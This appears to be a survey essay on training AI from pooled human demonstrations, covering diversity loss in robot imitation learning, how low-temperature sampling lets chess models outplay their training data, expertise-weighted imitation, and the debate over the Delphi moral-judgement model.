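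Recent work has changed the training method to preserve rarer strategies. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) found that ordinary diffusion policies increasingly favour one strategy as training continues. Its method changes how training pairs random noise with demonstrated actions. On the T-shaped block, this raised the use of the less common strategy from 2.4% to 35%, with about the same success rate. On two tasks with four strategies each, it preserved all four, but success fell from 100% to 93% on one and from 87% to 73% on the other. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) reports both higher success and higher diversity than a diffusion policy on D3IL, but it uses one version of its method tuned for success and another tuned for diversity.

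A policy can also lose strategies after training. A diffusion or similar policy runs faster if it turns noise into an action in one step instead of several. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) tested this shortcut on D3IL's obstacle task. One large model succeeded about as often as before, but the number of successful routes it used fell from 19 to 8. Three other models succeeded at least 99.5% of the time and always took the same route. A developer who measured only success rates would have missed this loss of variety.

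Variety is more useful at some stages of a task than at others. *MARS Policy* (2026) proposes keeping several possible actions only at the stages that need them. A robot could then pass an obstacle on either side but insert a plug the same way each time.

### What pooling costs in robot data

According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), an earlier study, robomimic, found that robots trained on 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill succeeded less often than those trained on 200 from one experienced operator. Skill and the number of operators both changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

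In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained policies to place a square nut on a rod in simulation, using robomimic demonstrations from two experienced and two inexperienced operators. With a 25-second time limit, reaching a given success rate took 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced pair as from the experienced pair. Most of this gap arose because the policies copied the inexperienced operators' slowness. With a 100-second limit, the ratio fell to 1.11.

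If each demonstration kept its separate value in a half-and-half pool, the pool would need 1.22 times as many demonstrations as the experienced pair's set:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.55) ≈ 1.22

In fact it needed 13% more than that, or about 1.38 times as many. Neither a longer time limit nor sampling every demonstration equally often during training reduced this excess. On a second task, moving a can, the excess was 9%.

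With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, policies trained on an equal mix of demonstrations from the experienced and inexperienced pairs succeeded 47% of the time, less often than policies trained on the experienced pair alone (57%) or the inexperienced pair alone (52%). The mixed policies may have been switching between techniques that work separately but not together, although success rates can't confirm this.

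Pooling lowered success even among skilled people. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one of two experienced operators had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on both. If the pooled policy succeeded 40% of the time, a single-operator policy would succeed about 55% of the time. The policies already had a memory and could represent several possible actions, so these features don't guarantee that a policy will combine people's demonstrations well. Guo and colleagues also tried a diffusion policy in a smaller experiment, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it avoided the drop in success. This evidence all comes from four people and two simulated tasks.

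Other studies disagree about whether variety helps. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, found that success rose and then fell as the shapes of the demonstrated movements became more varied. The best amount of variety was lower when policies had more data or easier tasks. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) found that more diverse sets of demonstrations consistently produced higher success, including on robomimic's multi-operator data. The two papers measure variety differently. Luo and colleagues adjust for differences in where the target is, so their measure mostly reflects different ways of making the same movement. The other measure may also increase when demonstrations cover more situations, which would help a policy even if everyone acted alike in each situation.

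*HubEgo-100K* also cites a 2021 study, BC-Z, which observed that pooling demonstrations from several operators and robots made a single task harder to learn, but that pooling across many tasks overcame this. Pooling may therefore do less harm to large models that learn many tasks at once than it did in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

### Texts by many writers

Language models learn from written demonstrations through cross-entropy, predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. Conditioning on history works best in this setting. Suppose half the demonstrations come from a writer who opens with a greeting and answers in lists, and half from a writer who does neither. An ideal model would greet the user half the time and use lists only in the replies that opened with a greeting. Each reply would match one writer's style, and the replies together would keep both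 styles in proportion.

Like annotators who label more examples, writers who produce more text have more influence if every word counts equally in training. Guo and colleagues saw the same effect when training robots. The slower operators provided half the demonstrations but 66% of the training samples.

A real model also has to learn which differences come from the writers. Each prompt often has only one written reply, so the training data rarely shows two people answering the same question. If a chatty writer handled most of the medical prompts and a formal writer handled most of the legal ones, the model may keep both styles but tie them to the subjects instead of the people.

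Shared instructions and editing remove variation before training begins. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, all wrote for the same company under its guidance. If an editor then rewrites every reply in a house style, the model can learn only the edited version and will sound mostly like the editor. That is what a developer wants if the writers are there to extend the developer's own judgement. But an editor who removes a writer's hesitations to make the tone consistent also changes her meaning, because the reply now sounds certain about something she doubted.

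The way developers choose words from a trained model can give its replies a style that none of the writers has. Suppose every writer departs from the most common wording in 5% of places, each in her own way. A writer's 200-word replies would then contain about ten departures on average, and only about one reply in 28,500 would contain none. A model that always chooses the most likely next word would never depart from the common wording, even if it had learned every probability correctly, so it would always produce the kind of reply that the writers almost never write. Sampling words in proportion to their probabilities avoids this but also reproduces more of the writers' mistakes.

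The studies of narrowing described earlier are only indirect evidence that real models have such a voice, because finished models learn from web text and usually from RLHF as well as from written demonstrations. A narrow voice could also closely copy a single writer's.

A more direct test would apply a classifier that can identify the writers from replies kept out of training to replies the model produces before any RLHF. If the model had learned the mixture, the classifier would attribute the model's replies to different writers in roughly the right proportions, and about as confidently as it did the writers' own. If it attributed nearly all of them to one writer, training would have narrowed the model to that writer's style. Low confidence throughout would suggest a blend, provided that the classifier worked well on the writers' own replies to the same prompts.

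Developers could also label each training text with its writer, as the persona method does with teachers, and choose a label at the start of each conversation. The model's voice would then be consistent within a conversation, but the model normally wouldn't remember earlier ones. If two writers disagree on ten linked moral questions and a user asks each question in a new conversation, all ten answers will come from the same writer only about 0.2% of the time. Giving each user a permanent label would make the answers consistent, but her moral advice would then depend on which writer she happened to get.

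## When the composite performs better than every contributor

A model that always chooses the most likely next word can have a style that none of its writers has. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the same way of choosing can make it more skilled than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use their title word for cases in which

average reward of the learned policy > average reward of the best demonstrator

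Reward here means success by some standard outside the demonstrations, such as winning chess games. It doesn't come from a reward model fitted to people's judgements.

### Why a mixture can't do this, and a sharpened mixture can

In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' setting, every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the action in any given situation, and the model has unlimited data. Training with cross-entropy then produces exactly the mixture of the demonstrators' policies. The mixture's average reward is the mean of theirs, so it can't exceed the best demonstrator's. For example, if three demonstrators average 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the mixture averages 0.6.

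Developers can change the result without any retraining by sampling at a lower temperature, τ. In the usual form, this makes each output's probability proportional to

p^(1/τ)

where p is the probability the model learned. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches zero the model always gives its most likely output. (The paper's proofs use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

Suppose three chess players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise make a blunder that the other two never make.

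| | Best move | Blunder 1 | Blunder 2 | Blunder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Player B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Player C | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mixture | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mixture at τ = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Mixture at τ = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each player's most frequent choice is a blunder, but the most frequent choice in the mixture is the best move. This result depends on pooling. At τ = 0.5, a model of player A alone would play the best move only 31% of the time, because sharpening would make her usual blunder even more likely.

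Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as an implicit majority vote among the demonstrators. Unlike an ordinary vote, it adds up each player's whole set of probabilities. If each player instead cast one vote for her usual move, the three blunders would tie and the best move would get no votes. The winner also doesn't need a majority. In the jury theorem, where people vote between two options, those who are right 40% of the time do worse as a group. Here 40% is enough because the errors are spread across different moves.

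If all three players make the same blunder, the mixture gives it 60% and the best move 40%. At a low temperature, the composite then blunders nearly every time, so it plays worse than any of the three. If only two of them share a blunder, that blunder and the best move each get 40%. With these players, sharpening makes the composite play worse once more than two thirds of their errors fall on a single move.

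The demonstrators can also have different strengths. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and chooses at random among ten moves in endgames, while another does the reverse. On an equal mix of positions, each is right 55% of the time. The mixture is also right 55% of the time, but it gives each wrong move only a 5% chance, so its top choice is always correct. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that sharpening works in cases like this one, and even when there is a single demonstrator who plays perfectly apart from occasional random moves.

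### Chess models that outplayed their training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' 2024 chess experiment was new because its models' skill came entirely from imitating weaker players. The researchers trained small language models on the written moves of games from Lichess, a free chess site. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models had no access to the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Each then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

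At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The researchers compared the 1000-rated model's moves at the low temperature with moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the model's chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated best 30% of the time at the low temperature, compared with 23% at a temperature of 1. This fits the idea that weak players make reasonable moves until they blunder at a critical point, and that different players blunder in different ways.

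Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were too uniform. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In positions that occurred often in the data, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But this measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. With only three models, it is also hard to rule out the simpler explanation that a small model playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500, whatever its data.

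Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers on a reading-comprehension test, but that experiment did not compare the models with the people who produced their training data. The researchers say that their results are about removing errors and give no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

### Learning from specialists

A model can also surpass its sources in ways other than voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect skill denoising and describes two others. In skill selection, the model learns each subject mainly from people who know it. In skill generalisation, it combines facts from different people, none of whom knew them all.

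They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, so that the language models couldn't already know the facts. In the denoising test, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the trained model answered more than 80% of questions correctly by always giving its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

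Skill selection can work even without a low temperature, because it drops the assumption that every demonstrator is equally likely to respond in every situation. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are always right about their own subject and right 20% of the time about the other's. If each writes 90% of the texts on her own subject, a plain mixture answers 92% of questions correctly:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

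On an equal mix of questions, each expert alone would score only 60%. If they wrote equally often about both subjects, the mixture would also score 60%. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts a and b, a mixture can beat both only if the following is positive on average over the test questions:

(a's reward − b's reward) × (a's share of the texts − b's share)

The expert who writes more about a question must therefore tend to answer it better, but this alone doesn't guarantee that the mixture does better than every expert. If one expert is better at everything and writes more about everything, the average is positive, but the mixture still does worse than she would.

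In the experiment, the model answered almost perfectly when enough experts contributed, even if each knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts stuck more closely to what they knew. Voting would fail when non-experts share a misconception, and Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy. However, they seem to have generated each expert's errors separately, so the experiment may not have tested shared misconceptions.

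The finding matters for how developers distribute work. Assigning medical prompts to doctors may tie a writer's style to her subject, but it also lets the model learn medicine from someone who knows it, an advantage that is lost when prompts are assigned at random.

In tests of skill generalisation, one expert might know which town a singer comes from and another which region the town is in, and the model has to name the singer's region. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, while a simple shortcut based on which facts occur together got 20%. More varied wording in the training texts raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy above 60%, because at least one expert then knew each step.

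### Working out whom to imitate

If developers know who gave each demonstration, they can estimate how skilled each person is and give more weight to the better ones. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this without anyone grading the demonstrations, much as Dawid and Skene's method estimates annotators' reliability without correct labels. They assume that everyone is an imperfect version of the same ideal policy. With a fixed list of actions, the chance that a person takes a given action is

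ρ × ideal policy's probability + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

Here ρ is the person's expertise, from 0 for someone who acts at random to 1 for someone who follows the ideal policy. With four possible moves, a chess player with ρ = 0.2 would find the best one 40% of the time (0.2 + 0.8/4). Training fits the ideal policy and each person's expertise together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Expertise can also vary by situation, so one person might be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

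In one test, three simulated demonstrators had each mastered a different task. The table shows average rewards over all three tasks, where the maximum is about 1.

| How often each demonstrator acted correctly on tasks she hadn't mastered | Best demonstrator | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

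The method beat the best demonstrator only when the demonstrators were weak outside their own tasks. Trained on human demonstrations of a robot placing a nut on a rod, it succeeded 66% of the time on average across seven combinations of operators, compared with 62% for ordinary cloning with a memory. When both methods used all six operators' demonstrations, they tied at 78%. In chess endgames, the method ranked five groups of players in the same order as their real ratings, without access to those ratings.

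Its central assumption fails if people want different things. As with Dawid and Skene's method, a consistent minority looks unreliable. If seven of ten people always choose action A and the other three always choose B, the best fit gives the three an expertise of zero. A more flexible model of error might detect their consistency, but it would still need some basis for classifying B as a preference instead of a systematic mistake.

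Other methods depend on a guess about how good the demonstrators are. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) trains a model to pick out the good demonstrations in a mixed set. On a simulated walking robot, its precision averaged 20% when the researchers set the expected level of expertise at 0.1, and almost 100% when they set it at 0.3. When the set contained less expert data, precision was zero at settings from 0.1 to 0.4 and rose to 88% at 0.45.

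Developers who can measure success directly can use that measure to decide which contributor to follow. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, consider a learner with several imperfect teachers who give conflicting advice. A fixed mixture can do badly if even one teacher is bad. Multiplying the teachers' probabilities fails if each always takes a different action, because every product is then zero. A better rule is to follow, in each situation, the teacher who would earn the highest reward from that point on. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is at least as good as following the best single teacher throughout, since the learner starts with the most promising teacher and switches only when another would do better from the new situation. If one teacher is good at the beginning of a task and another at the end, switching between them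 can succeed even when each would fail alone.

When one teacher is best in every situation, this rule only copies her. Cheng and colleagues' own method therefore considers every available action, including ones no teacher would take, and chooses the one with the highest total of immediate reward and the reward the best teacher would be expected to earn afterwards. But the learner has to observe rewards during training to learn these values, so the outside standard has to exist before training begins. In the chess experiment, the researchers needed it only to test the finished models.

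### When there is no outside standard

The rules of chess determine who won, whatever the players think. Many annotation questions have no comparable rules to determine the answer, so sharpening a mixture of people's values can do something quite different from removing mistakes.

Suppose 40% of contributors give one answer to a moral question and the rest divide equally among three others. The probabilities are the same as in the chess example, so at τ = 0.1 the composite gives the most popular answer 99.7% of the time. But nobody has established that the other answers are mistakes, so the only certain effect of sharpening is to almost eliminate the answers of 60% of the contributors, much as reward optimisation amplifies a majority.

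Lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raises the composite's rate of agreement with a randomly chosen contributor from 28% (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) to 40%. A developer could report this as better performance, but the measure depends only on how common each answer is, so it would rise by the same amount if the most common answer were a shared prejudice.

Some of the variation in moral judgements still comes from slips, which are errors by the contributors' own standards. Suppose 70% of contributors believe that a reply is acceptable and 30% believe that it isn't, and everyone gives the opposite of their settled answer 15% of the time. The pooled answers are then 64% acceptable and 36% unacceptable. Sharpening the pooled answers removes the minority's view along with the slips. If developers instead sharpen a separate model of each contributor and then mix the results, they recover the 70/30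 split.

In that case each person's settled view is the standard, so the composite can be more faithful to the contributors than their own recorded answers are. The method needs enough judgements from each person to tell slips from beliefs, and it does not remove a prejudice that a person holds consistently.

Combining people's knowledge is riskier when values are involved. Suppose a woman thinks it wrong to kill animals that feel pain, but believes that fish don't feel any. A man believes that fish do feel pain, but sees nothing wrong with killing animals for food. A model that combined her principle with his belief would conclude that killing fish is wrong, which neither of them accepts. If he is right about fish, the conclusion would be an improvement by her own standard, and she might accept it once she learned that fish feel pain, but he would have no reason to accept it.

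### The Delphi experiment

Delphi is the most prominent attempt to build a general moral judge from pooled judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, along with a public website. Delphi is a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Users could type in an action and get a verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

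On situations held out of its training data, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time. This is evidence that Delphi predicts their judgements accurately, but the test can't show that Delphi's moral judgement is better than theirs, because a version that avoided one of their prejudices would score lower.

The website attracted more than four million queries, and some of the answers were poor. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also easily prompted racist and sexist answers, and a disclaimer appeared on the site within days. Few contributors can have had a view on presents worth $15 million, so an answer like that probably reflects how the model generalised from their judgements more than what they believed.

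In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) defend pooling with a method that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951: collecting many people's judgements of particular cases and looking for the patterns behind them. They argue that learning from cases works better than a few abstract rules when principles conflict, as when someone lies to protect another person's feelings. It also reduces the influence of researchers' own values, they argue, because researchers don't have to decide which principles to build in. On this view, a composite can improve on individual judgements by finding regularities that no contributor could have stated.

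Jiang and colleagues don't claim that pooling judgements is enough. Their contributors were mostly educated, white Americans, and they accept that a model trained this way can absorb prejudices its contributors share, just as a chess model can absorb blunders its players share. Rawls later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", revising principles to fit considered judgements and rejecting common judgements that conflict with justice. Jiang and colleagues accordingly want to constrain models like Delphi with top-down principles. They also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard from outside the pool, as Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* describes.

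This weakens one of the researchers' arguments for pooling. If principles of justice are used to correct the crowd's judgements, someone has to choose the principles and decide when they override those judgements. Learning from cases was meant to spare the researchers from making these choices.

### The case against a composite moral judge

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, consider the whole project a category error. They compare it with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the mean guess was very close to the truth. They argue that morality, unlike the ox's weight, has no single answer that people can check, so an average of moral judgements has no correct value to approach.

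They also object that the average often reflects the majority or the status quo. Discrimination against Roma people has majority support in some parts of Europe, and many Americans once accepted slavery. A model trained on those populations' judgements could reproduce such views. A later version of the critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), adds that such a model can at best mimic the population it learned from, at the time researchers collected the data.

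The two objections are compatible if a better answer than the majority's exists but nobody can look it up. The majority can be wrong about the Roma only if there is a better answer. Even someone who believes in moral truth then has a problem that chess players don't, because the judgements alone can't show whether a minority has made scattered mistakes, which a vote should remove, or has noticed a mistake that everyone else shares.

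Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of what people judge, without endorsing those judgements as correct. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that tells users an action is wrong is prescribing behaviour, whatever its makers intended. Their reply is convincing for a public website that answers moral questions, but less convincing if researchers use the same model only to estimate what a named population would say, and report the result as an estimate.

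Another test of improvement is whether the composite is more coherent than its contributors. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examined which moral theories Delphi's answers fit best, rather than how well they agreed with people's. A composite could do well on such a test if pooling removed people's inconsistencies. But a consistently applied prejudice is also coherent, so coherence can't replace an independent standard.

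Asking people whether they accept the composite's verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions to an AI's moral verdicts depend partly on whether the verdicts match their existing beliefs. A high approval rating could therefore mean that the composite had improved on people's judgements, or just that it had repeated them.

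Talat and colleagues' deepest objection is that averaging existing judgements leaves out the debate through which moral views improve. They argue that societies abandoned slavery, and increasingly accept gay and transgender people, because dissenters challenged what most people believed. They call the result of averaging "populism without democracy". At a low temperature, a model would drop the dissenters' answers altogether. Dissenters could still argue with other people, so the damage depends on how much people come to rely on the model instead of debate.

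Also, no contributor can answer for the composite's verdicts. A crowdworker who calls an action wrong can give her reasons, hear objections and change her mind. But once developers have merged her judgement with many others, she has no control over the resulting verdicts and usually doesn't know about them. Talat and colleagues describe the product as a moral common sense "which no one individual holds or is accountable for". In chess, a winning move that was nobody's usual choice does no harm, because the losing player can see on the board why it was good. Someone who receives a moral verdict from a composite can't check it this way or ask a contributor to explain it.
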